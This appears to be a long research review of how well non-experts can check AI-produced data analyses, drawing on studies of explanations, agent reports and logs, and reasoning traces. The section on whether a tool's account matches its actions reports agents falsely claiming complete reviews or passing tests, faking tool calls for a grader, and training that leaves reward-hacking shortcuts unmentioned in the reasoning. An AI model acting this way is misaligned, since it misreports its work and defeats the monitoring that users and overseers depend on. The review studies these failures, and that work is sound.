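Experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason provide some independent support for showing the other side. The AI gave reasons for its answer when a user's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. The method depended on asking people after every problem how much they trusted the AI, and the researchers couldn't estimate trust accurately enough from behaviour alone. A designer could avoid this problem by always showing both sides, but users would have more to read.

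People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its value. In the exam study, participants rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, although a different model had written it afterwards. They rated the full reasoning helpful only 56.5% of the time. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. But they judged a smaller share of answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%).

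### Why the results conflict

The kind of problem seems to matter. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit the LSAT because the questions are also in words. A reader can compare each step of the explanation with the passage. In the puzzles, the reader first has to translate sentences into shapes and positions. But the researchers also used different models for the two tasks, and the explanations may have differed in quality, so the researchers can't say how much each factor contributed. A written explanation of a spreadsheet formula may be closer to the LSAT, and a description of a complicated chart closer to the puzzles.

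Results also differed by whether people could check the answer and whether they did. In the exam study, people who said they knew the answer to a problem judged 80.0% of the AI's answers correctly without an explanation, and none of the explanations improved on that. People who said they couldn't solve the problem judged 46.7% correctly without an explanation and between 51.2% and 58.9% with one, while guessing would have given them 50%. These subgroups are small, so the exact figures may not replicate.

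Sources give people another way to check an answer, but most people don't use them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may explain only part of the difference. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every chatbot's sources.

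Warren and colleagues put the documents in the same window as the verdict, and all but three participants opened at least one. Explanations may have made no significant difference to reliance because people could compare them with the evidence. People did read less when they had an explanation. Among those without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Participants could also choose to do more research instead of using the verdict, which made caution easy, but an office manager with a deadline may not have that option.

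An explanation is most useful for catching a mistake when it contains visible signs of that mistake. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil began with "yes", then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts Brazil at roughly half. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People accepted those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions were accidental and affected only three questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

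In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 people an AI's judgement of a moral situation with its reasoning and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. People reported one in 69.0% of cases where the researchers had inserted a contradiction, 66.3% where they had added an invented detail and 39.4% where they had removed a necessary step. When the reasoning had no error, 15.5% of people still reported one. Confident wording reduced the odds of spotting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but had little effect on agreement or trust. People who agreed with the AI's judgement tended to trust it and were less likely to report an error. Everyday users probably notice fewer errors than these participants did, because nobody asks them to look for any.

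Omissions may also help explain the results of the hiring experiment. The AI could reason sensibly from education and experience, and the only visible fault would be that personality fit was missing. The one-line program that averages the flight delays has a similar fault. It lacks a step to exclude the cancelled flights, but it contains no contradiction or invented data, and a fluent explanation of the program could easily leave out the same step.

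## Can non-specialists find errors in an automated analysis?

Most of the experiments on explanations used exam questions, puzzles or factual claims. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested data analysis by asking business people to find the mistakes in an AI's answers to questions about sales.

### Ten professionals and eight flawed analyses

The ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development. All had a degree and used marketing data at least once a month, but none had worked in programming or data science. Each judged the AI's answers to eight questions about 27 weeks of sales at a hypothetical TV company, such as why sales suddenly peaked on certain dates.

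For each question, Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, wrote code, retrying until it ran without an error. It then described its methods and results in plain language. Participants saw only this description, which Virk and Liu corrected by hand where it didn't match the code, so participants had a more reliable account than an ordinary user would get.

The survey also encouraged people to check carefully. A highlighted note with every task warned that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

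Even so, the ten participants found no flaw consistently, and many flaws were noticed by only one person. Every participant missed some of the flaws that Virk and Liu called safety-critical, meaning that they could lead to a bad decision if unnoticed.

Lack of technical knowledge explains only part of this result. Of the flaws participants reported, 72% involved technical content, so people without training could sometimes criticise a statistical method. About 41% required neither technical nor marketing knowledge.

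Some of the misses are debatable, because Virk and Liu decided what counted as a flaw. For example, when the AI looked for the best way to increase sales, it considered only spending levels the company had already tried. None of the ten objected, but a statistician might defend the AI, since the data doesn't cover levels nobody has tried. Every analysis contained at least one flaw, so the survey also can't show how often the same people would have rejected a sound one.

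### One analysis in detail

One task was to choose a model for predicting sales. The AI compared linear regression, which assumes straight-line relationships, with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It trained both on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest, using the mean squared error:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

Here yᵢ is the actual sales figure, ŷᵢ is the prediction and n is the number of predictions. The random forest had the lower error, about 133,936,095, so the AI concluded that this model predicted sales better.

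That comparison doesn't show whether either model is any good. The square root of the error is about 11,573, so a typical prediction missed by very roughly that much, in whatever units the file used for sales. Such forecasts would be almost useless if sales were usually around 20,000, but excellent if they were around 2 million. The description didn't include a sales figure to compare with the error. Someone who had never heard of a squared error could still have asked how far off the forecasts usually were.

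The test was probably also too short. If the file has one row per week, a fifth of it is only five or six weeks, and one model could easily beat another by luck over so few weeks.

A marketing associate saw no obvious deficiencies and thought comparing two models was productive. A real estate manager wanted to use more of the data for testing than for training, which would have left less data to train the models. A chief marketing officer came closer to identifying the problem, complaining that no data or illustration backed up the results and that "we're just supposed to trust the results." Some participants wanted to see the forecasts on a chart, which would have let them compare predicted and actual sales.

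### Clearer steps and technical alternatives

Virk and Liu suspected that people overlooked the AI's decisions because they were buried in paragraphs, or accepted them because they couldn't think of alternatives. They recruited 18 more people for a second survey, with new AI answers to the same questions. Each person saw four answers laid out as separate steps and four that also gave two alternatives for each decision.

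The layout made the clearest difference on a question about pricing. The AI had to estimate how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. When the analysis was split into separate steps, 8 of 9 people noticed this, compared with 5 of the 10 who read the original text in the first survey. When the steps came with technical alternatives, only 4 of 9 did.

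Separate steps probably make a mistake like this easier to see, because a reader can compare the single price with the range in the question. But with groups this small, a difference as large as 8 of 9 versus 5 of 10 would appear about one time in seven even if the layout had no effect. The second survey also used newly generated answers, so the layout wasn't the only thing that changed.

The alternatives were often too technical to help. For the sales model, one alternative was R², a measure of fit from 0% to 100% that is much easier to interpret than an error of 133,936,095. Participants still found more flaws in that analysis when they saw only the steps.

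On four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found far more flaws than people who saw only the steps, although the flaws weren't directly related to the alternatives. Virk and Liu suggest that reading alternatives may make people think harder. But the difference may also come from the participants themselves. Each participant alternated between the two layouts, and the alternatives did better on tasks 1, 3, 5 and 7, while the steps alone did better on tasks 2, 4 and 8. If the layouts alternated strictly from task to task, the same nine people produced the better results on all seven of these tasks, and they may have been better at finding flaws.

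A newer model would probably test the whole price range, so these surveys are weak evidence of how often today's tools make such mistakes. They also can't show whether people would have done better if they had seen the code.

### Would seeing the code have helped?

Even people who have taken a programming course often misread generated code. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 32 students who had completed one introductory Python course. Each student read five short problem descriptions and predicted the correct output for three inputs. They then read code written for each problem by Code Llama, an older open model, and predicted the code's output.

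Students got all three outputs right for 59% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the programs. They did significantly worse when the code contained a bug. More than half mentioned Python features they didn't know, such as `[::-1]`, which reverses a word.

In one problem, the program had to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list alphabetically. Given "cat" and "dog", it should return "god" and "tac". One faulty version reversed the words again after sorting, so it would return "dog" and "cat". A student who answered "god" and "tac" for this version would be describing the intended program instead of the one on the screen.

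At least once, 29 of the 32 students predicted the same output for the description and the code when the code produced something else, even though the researchers had reminded them that the code might contain bugs. An office manager who had never taken a programming course would probably find the code even harder to follow. But predicting exact outputs is harder than noticing that something is wrong. Half the students described cases where they thought the code was wrong but couldn't work out what it would produce.

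### How scientists and analysts check

Many scientists depend on code but have little formal training in programming. For *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, O'Brien (2025) surveyed 199 researchers at the University of Michigan who had tried AI for programming, and interviewed 14 of them. The typical survey respondent had six years of programming experience, but the interviewees often worked in languages or libraries they knew only slightly.

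Eleven of the 14 checked generated code by running it and looking at the output. Only two mentioned testing it systematically. Four relied on the model's own explanations, which O'Brien calls circular because those explanations need checking too.

Most interviewees were confident that they could catch mistakes. Ten of them supplied records of their conversations with AI tools, and O'Brien found three cases in which a researcher had apparently missed a change or a difference that could affect the research:

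- One researcher asked ChatGPT for a program that followed the signal-processing steps in a published paper. The program smoothed the data over a window twice as long as it should have been. A section labelled "merge close bursts" never merged anything. The researcher noticed nothing unusual until O'Brien asked about it.
- Another asked which of two attention checks to use in an online experiment. ChatGPT chose one for its coding style and error handling. But one check told people to turn up their volume and try again, while the other didn't mention the volume and allowed up to two more attempts. The researcher had let ChatGPT make a decision about the design of the experiment.
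- A third asked for a new feature in a program that recorded video. ChatGPT added it but removed the instructions that turned the cameras on. The researcher found out the next day that there was no data from the night.

The missing recordings were easy to notice once someone looked for them. Running the program and looking at the result didn't reveal the bad smoothing, because the output still looked like a signal. The smoothing error may not have changed the study's conclusions, and there are too few records to tell how common such mistakes are. But the records show that people who regularly write code can miss errors when the output looks normal.

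Professional analysts check both the method and the data. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) gave 22 of them a tool that displayed the AI's explanation and code alongside tables they could search and sort. The analysts often began by working out what the AI had done. Once they noticed a problem, they checked whether the data made sense. They frequently used the tables to understand the code, and vice versa.

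In a hypothetical example from the paper, an analyst wants to know how many different products bought in November were later returned, but asks the AI how many "items" were returned. The AI answers five, the number of units returned, but the right answer is two. The analyst reads the explanation, skims the code and accepts the answer, then discovers the mistake because two colleagues did the work themselves. A table of the returned orders would have made it easy to see that there were only two products.

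People who can't read code may be able to check a table, but a quick look isn't always enough. O'Brien notes that in an earlier study of spreadsheet users, one person accepted a summary table because it had the right shape, although its numbers were wrong.

### Mistakes that leave no sign

What a user can find depends on where the mistake appears, as well as on what the user knows.

| Where the mistake appears | Example | Who could notice it |
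|---|---|---|
| In the code | A smoothing window twice the intended length | Someone who can read the code and knows the right length |
| In a plain description of the method | A plan to increase sales by adjusting a competitor's online advertising | Anyone who knows that the company doesn't control its competitor |
| In neither | An analysis of sales peaks that leaves out holidays | Someone who thinks of holidays without a prompt |

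The last two examples come from Virk and Liu, whose participants noticed explicit errors more often than omissions. Most didn't notice that the analysis of sales peaks ignored seasonal effects, although marketers know about holiday shopping. When the AI added new variables to help predict sales, nobody named the important ones it had left out. People had the relevant knowledge, but nothing in the description prompted them to use it.

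Mistakes of this kind seem to be common. *MUSE* (2026) sorts the mistakes that data-science agents made during a user study. Of these, 56% were unchecked assumptions about what the data meant or how it was organised, and another 16% were failures to inspect missing data. The flight tool that counted cancelled flights as zero minutes late made this sort of mistake. A further 12% involved judging a model on a single split of the data, as the AI did in the sales example.

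Warnings may not solve the problem. Participants in the *MUSE* study were more inclined to act on warnings that came with a practical fix. Warnings about the subject or the meaning of the data led to only two revisions and one question. This is discouraging because the user may be the only person who knows what a zero in the file means.

Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Visualizing*, found undisclosed choices in charts that ChatGPT made for people without training in data analysis or design. Two participants received line charts of film budgets and box-office revenue over time that were nearly identical, except that the trends were opposite. ChatGPT had averaged the films' figures for each year for one person and added them up for the other, without pointing out the choice to either. Each chart looked reasonable on its own, and neither participant had reason to suspect that another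 method would reverse the trend.

The researchers also gave the participants' first requests to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose charts had fewer design flaws. But Claude left out some data without mentioning it, including film genres with very few films and cars listed with zero horsepower. Dropping those cars was probably right, since a zero is almost certainly a missing value, but users can't judge an exclusion they don't know about.

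### How often do people check?

The participants in Virk and Liu's surveys knew they were looking for mistakes. Lee and colleagues let people use ChatGPT more naturally. Their 20 participants completed 60 sessions with data on films or cars, with no time limit, and wrote down what they had learned. Across all the sessions, the researchers counted a total of three attempts to verify the data or calculations.

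Several participants said they didn't fully trust ChatGPT, but they usually reacted only when something looked wrong. They recorded 11 factually incorrect conclusions, none of them copied from ChatGPT. Ten came from participants misreading charts that had design problems. Most participants were students and nothing depended on their answers, so they may have checked less than they would at work.

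*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, often by comparing it with other sources. About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, which doesn't help with errors that show no such signs.

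*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) gives another estimate, based on records of real conversations. It examined 489,283 AI answers that were followed by another message from the user. In about three-quarters of cases, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. An AI model classified these replies as accepting the answer, checking it (for example, "What is your source?") or challenging it, and 28.7% of them checked or challenged it.

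This figure is consistent with the survey, because someone who questions one answer in ten also checks "sometimes". Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five such replies, the tenth with the most questioning had a rate of about 71% or higher. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than help with writing.

Conversation records miss a lot of what people do. An office manager who read the airline ranking and closed the window would not be in the sample, because they sent no further message. One who counted the flights by hand and then asked for a chart would count as accepting the answer. The records also don't show whether the original answer was right, so a user who challenges a correct answer counts the same as one who catches an error.

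A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checks and challenges that the model had identified in a sample, but nobody measured how many it missed. The conversations came from people who shared them publicly or agreed to their collection, and covered many subjects besides data analysis.

People may question finished work less than other answers. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its Claude models from one week in January 2026. In the 12% that produced code, documents or similar output, users gave more detailed instructions than in other conversations but were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points) or check facts (by 3.7 points).

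Anthropic suggests that polished output may seem to need no further questioning. But people may also have tested code or shown documents to colleagues outside the chat, and some tasks may have depended more on appearance than on facts.

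## Does the account a tool gives match what it did?

A user checking finished work usually starts with what the tool shows about it. This can be a *log* of the code and commands that ran, a description the model writes afterwards, or the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

Suppose the office manager's tool had shown its reasoning, its code and its closing summary. The reasoning might include "cancelled flights may appear as zeros, so I should leave them out". The code might average every row anyway, and the summary might read "I compared average delays for completed flights". Only the code would show that the average included the two cancelled flights.

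### What makes a log different

The software that runs the model, rather than the model itself, logs each command as it executes it. The log therefore contains the operations but not the reasons for them. The line of Python that averages the delay column looks the same whether the model decided to count the cancelled flights or never noticed them. Comments in the code don't establish which happened, because the model writes those too and Python ignores them.

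The agent also must not be able to tamper with the log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) describes an incident in which agents expected a grader to inspect their transcripts. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

When a model finishes a task and then describes what it did, the description is new text. The model can usually still read the log of its actions, but nothing guarantees that the description will match the log. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, because the model continues from that reasoning. But the answer may also depend on something missing from the reasoning, or contradict its conclusion.

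### How much of the work a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' accounts with their logs in 5,851 sessions from the public collection SWE-chat. In these sessions, developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects, and the agents made 355,942 tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command.

The researchers collected up to three records from each session: the plan the agent stated, the log and the agent's final report. They used a language model to split the plans into steps and the reports into claims. Software then sorted the steps, claims and tool calls into six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. To link each claim to an action, the researchers used simple rules to search the log for any file or command mentioned in the claim, and they used the language model for most of the remaining cases.

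On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. This figure is low partly because reports were short and the method linked each claim to at most one action. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims, so even a flawless report of that length could have covered only 7% of the actions.

The researchers also tested how much of the log someone could reconstruct from the report alone. They used a language model as the reader. It listed the types of action that the report implied, and the researchers scored the list with F1, which combines *precision* (the share of listed actions that match the log) and *recall* (the share of logged actions that the list includes):

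F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average F1 score was 0.202, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as recovering about a fifth of the work. But short reports score low even when everything in them is correct. A list that correctly named seven of 59 actions and nothing else would have 100% precision, 12% recall and an F1 of 0.21. The low average therefore doesn't mean that four-fifths of what the reports contained was wrong.

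A short report can be adequate if it omits only unimportant actions. A report on the flight data could skip ten commands that adjusted a chart, but it would need to include the one that set how zeros were interpreted. The study didn't measure how important the missing actions were. Reports were almost as complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code as in other sessions, with a difference of about 1.6 percentage points, so an incomplete report is a poor indicator that something went wrong.

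### Do reports describe the plan instead of the work?

Agents abandoned an average of 28% of the steps they had planned. To see whether their reports reflected this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich calculated a "repair" score for the 2,327 sessions with all three records:

repair = C(report, plan) − C(report, log)

C is the share of the report's actions that also appear, in the same order, in the other record. A positive score means the report resembles the plan more than the work. Scores varied widely around a median of zero, but they tended to be higher when agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. The researchers conclude that when agents abandon their plans, their reports tend to resemble the original plan more closely than the work.

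Part of this pattern comes from how the score is calculated. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan also appears in the log, so the score can't be above zero. The highest possible score rises as the agent drops more of the plan. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence of drift than it seems, but a report that matches the plan still doesn't prove that the agent followed it.

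### Claims with nothing behind them

The language model labelled 35.3% of all the claims in the reports as having no support in the log. To test these labels, the researchers checked 99 claims by hand without seeing how the model had labelled them. They found 63 unsupported, while the model had labelled only 33 that way. The two sets of labels agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the researchers draw no conclusions from the 35.3% figure.

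The hand-checked figure isn't an estimate for all reports either, because the researchers took the 99 claims only from cases that the simple rules couldn't settle, and chose them to cover each kind of verdict the model gave.

In one example, an agent reported "All tests pass" but had only searched the text of the test files and never run a test. The tests might well have passed if someone had run them. In another, the agent reported a new pull request (a proposed change to a shared project), but the log contained no command that could have created one. An equivalent in data analysis would be a tool reporting "I checked the file for missing values" when the log contains no command that looks for any.

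Smyth and colleagues tested this kind of claim under controlled conditions. They gave twelve models five tasks that each required reviewing a set of files, such as turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief. The files were short enough for every model to read in full. The researchers counted a file as read if the model had seen even one line unique to that file.

By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68%. The final reports from those 774 runs divided as follows:

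| What the report conveyed | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|
| A complete review | 52.8% |
| No mention of the gap | 27.5% |
| An admission that the review was incomplete | 19.6% |

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that wrongly reported a complete review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. More capable models from the same company were no more likely to disclose gaps in their reviews. Requiring agents to delegate to other agents increased the number of files read, but most reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

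Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, though they didn't test this. They used another AI model to classify the reports. They designed the tasks to be demanding, with evidence scattered across many files, so an agent with one small spreadsheet would probably leave less unread.

Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents on building and improving other agents. The records contradicted nine of the agents' final reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. A user can therefore trust "I couldn't open two of the files" more than "I reviewed every file".

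False reports also occur in ordinary use. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 coding sessions, including many from SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. In nearly 23% of them, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. This share grew over time even as the episodes as a whole became less frequent, but the growth was not statistically significant within either editor-based or command-line tools alone.

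The study could count only the problems that developers noticed and mentioned. If the office manager's tool had falsely reported that it excluded cancelled flights, the manager would probably have believed it, and the study would have missed the error.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Researchers knew by 2023 that a model's written reasoning could leave out what had determined its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. On some tasks it often did. On others it rarely did, which suggests that the models weren't relying much on their written reasoning for those tasks. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues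 found that newer models, trained to reason at length, often used a hint in the question without acknowledging it.

Training can make a model's written reasoning even less informative. To estimate training's effect, Google analysed an existing training run, looking at how often the model took shortcuts and whether its reasoning mentioned them. A shortcut means earning a good score without properly doing the task, for instance by writing code that only works on the test cases.

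Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of the model's shortcuts that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run after Google had removed visibility of the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

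This was a small run and not part of any model Google released. Even at its end, the reasoning mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts, so reading it would still have exposed many of them. But the result suggests that if a company trains a model to keep embarrassing sentences out of its displayed reasoning, customers may see cleaner reasoning while the work gets worse. In March 2026, OpenAI reaffirmed a commitment not to apply this kind of pressure directly to the reasoning of its most advanced models.

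Models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It finds that later training can make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI expects both trends to make reasoning less useful for monitoring as models improve.

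### Full reasoning, summaries and empty boxes

Products differ in how much of this reasoning they reveal. According to the blogger Sean Goedecke, writing about GPT-5, developers who use DeepSeek or Qwen models receive the reasoning word for word, but OpenAI hides its models' reasoning. Developers can request a summary instead, and OpenAI's documentation recommends doing so for debugging and for understanding the model's reasoning.

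When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model in September 2024, it said it hid the raw reasoning because of user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the text for signs of misbehaviour. It argued that monitoring works only if the model can reason freely, without being trained to make the text acceptable to users. Google's results support that argument. Hiding the raw reasoning may therefore make it more reliable for the developer's monitors, but users have to accept a summary they can't compare with the original.

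OpenAI provides the full reasoning of some models, including the two freely downloadable ones described in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*. The same report has a section on hallucinated chains of thought, so even complete reasoning can contain invented material.

Summaries can be very short. Only 670 of the 5,851 SWE-chat sessions contained any separate reasoning text, and the typical passage was 40 characters long, about the length of "Checking the file for cancelled flights." Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think these passages were probably summaries. A reader can't tell from a sentence like that whether the model found any cancelled flights or what it did with them.

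Sometimes the summary is missing because of a fault. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a participant confirmed that short summaries came back empty for three models, although longer ones still worked. An empty box may therefore mean that the model wrote no reasoning, the company hides it, or the display is broken.

Displays can also change after people have started to rely on them. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users complained that the detailed reasoning had disappeared from AI Studio, Google's tool for trying out its models.

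### What a lay user can infer

| What the tool shows | What the user can reasonably infer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Code and a log of what ran | The tool carried out these operations | Why it chose them, and whether they suit the question |
| A report written afterwards | Any problem it admits is probably real | Whether the tool did everything the report describes |
| Full reasoning | These possibilities came up before the answer | Whether the tool acted on them, and what else affected the answer |
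| A summary of the reasoning | Roughly what the tool was working on | What the summary left out, as well as everything uncertain about full reasoning |
| No reasoning | Nothing about how carefully the tool worked | Whether it considered any alternatives |

Full reasoning can be useful even if it isn't faithful. If it mentions that zeros might stand for cancelled flights, the manager can check the file for that problem. But if it doesn't mention cancellations, the manager can't conclude that there are none. Readers often miss omissions, which were also the most frequent fault Park and colleagues found in the reasoning of six models.

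A lay user can sometimes check a report against the log without reading code. If, according to the report, the tool excluded cancelled flights, the manager can ask the tool to run a count of the flights in each average and compare the result with a count by hand. The manager needs to look at the program's output, because the sentence below it is another description written by the model.

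## Which ways of showing the work help people check it?

Some checks, such as counting ten flights by hand, take a minute, but many take much longer, and users have to decide whether they are worth the trouble. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as the result of that decision. People can accept an AI's answer without effort, or they can work to solve the problem themselves or check the answer. They are more likely to check when checking is easier or being right matters more to them. On this view, many explanations fail to reduce overreliance because using them takes about as much effort as doing the task.

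### When does a check pay?

Vasconcelos and colleagues set out their argument in words. In a simple numerical version, a check pays if

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the error, L is the loss the user would avoid, and c is the effort of checking.

Suppose the office manager gets a travel forecast with a 5% chance of an error that would cost $400. Reading the tool's code would take $10 worth of the manager's time and have a 30% chance of revealing the error if there is one. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.30 × $400 = $6, so the manager should skip the check. A display that raises the chance of detection to 80% and cuts the cost of checking to $2 would make the check worthwhile, because the expected benefit would be $16. Either improvement alone would also be enough.

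In practice, the manager has to guess how often the tool is wrong. A manager who guessed 0.5% would value even the better check at only $1.60 and skip it. So a display can make checking easier but still discourage it by making the tool look more reliable than it is.

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five online experiments with 731 people. A simulated AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze, and it was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw a highlighted path to that exit, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The path made no clear difference in mazes of 10 or 25 squares a side. In mazes of 50 squares a side, which are hard to solve unaided, it made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong suggestions.

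The same path written out as directions ("left, up, right") helped no more than giving no explanation. In an exploratory test, 15 people saw a path that turned blue after crossing a wall, and they accepted none of the AI's wrong answers. People also relied less on wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

The form in which information is shown can determine whether it helps people check an answer. But mazes are an easy case, because every wrong answer had a visible fault and the researchers knew where to put the blue line. A data tool can't highlight a mistake it hasn't detected, but it can show the choices it made so that someone who knows more about the subject can judge them.

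### Choices that a clinician can read

Sivaraman and colleagues recommend intermediate artifacts for this purpose. Examples include TempoQL's queries and the concepts in HACHI, the system for building medical prediction models.

*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes HACHI, in which an AI agent reads clinical notes and proposes concepts as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient lost consciousness. The agent answers each question for every patient, and a simple statistical model gives each answer a weight. The agent then tries to replace each concept with one that predicts better. After each round, the team reviews a web page with the concepts, the agent's answers for each patient and the cases the model got wrong. The team can then rewrite the agent's instructions in plain language or change the data.

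The researchers measured accuracy by *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. It equals the chance that the model assigns a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

The first model in the brain-injury project had a high AUC of 0.92, but its list of five concepts gave the team reasons to doubt it. The concept "brain bleed" revealed the leaked information, which came largely from patients who had arrived from other hospitals with a diagnosis. Another concept recorded only whether a note mentioned a particular coma scale, which depends more on how staff write notes than on the patient. In the second round, a normal score on that scale appeared to increase the risk of injury, the opposite of what clinicians expected.

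The list didn't reveal a gap in accuracy between two hospital campuses. After the third round, the team calculated the AUC separately for each campus and found 0.93 at one and 0.71 at the other. The first campus had supplied three times as many patients. When the team gave the campuses equal weight, the AUC at the second campus rose to 0.80 and the first stayed at 0.93.

A second project predicted kidney injury after surgery. Its team, which included an anaesthesiologist, noticed that the first ten concepts described the patients but not their operations. The default instructions had caused this gap. After the team told the agent to consider surgical risks, among other changes, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.70. A third round with more precise definitions raised it to 0.73, but did not improve it for patients from later months (0.77 before, 0.76 after).

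Virk and Liu's participants rarely spotted things like a missing category. The kidney team had only ten short items to read and a specialist who knew what belonged on the list. Both the kidney team and the brain-injury team also had data scientists, who turned the feedback into new instructions and code. The brain-injury team consisted of one clinician, one data analyst and three data scientists.

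These are case studies by members of the research team, and they had no comparison group that received the same help without the readable concepts. They are good evidence that experts can find serious problems this way, but not that a clinician could do it alone.

Choosing what to show is also difficult. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest considering how an experienced person would do the task, which choices depend on values or expert intuition, and where a different answer might change the problem. They think showing when each note was written could have exposed the brain-injury leak earlier.

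### Reviewing an agent's work afterwards

Agents that work alone usually leave a trace of their steps for people to read at the end. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people check these traces. They ran three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

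In the first study, people ran several tasks at once and could read the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Three people noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer.

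The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and only two participants noticed. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who realised this wanted to handle it differently, so the task had no single right answer until someone chose an approach. Participants found the trace long, repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else.

Recordings can be slow to check as well. In *ReUseIt*, Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026) gave six daily users of language models the screen recordings and step lists of three failed web tasks. They took about 15 minutes each to find the problems. In one typical mistake, the agent pressed the "+" next to "children" to add an adult. Liu and colleagues propose having the agent check the state of the page at key points and showing users those checks instead of a full replay. The checks also let the agent correct itself, and its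 success rate on 15 tasks rose from 24.2% to 70.1%.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study compared three summaries of an agent's finished work: a flowchart of its actions, a short text with clickable evidence, and a specification listing the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. The full trace was always available.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
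|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, so some of the difference may come from how hard those tasks were. The reasons participants gave are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages that judgement because it can show a sensible sequence of steps while hiding a mistake in one of them.

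### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

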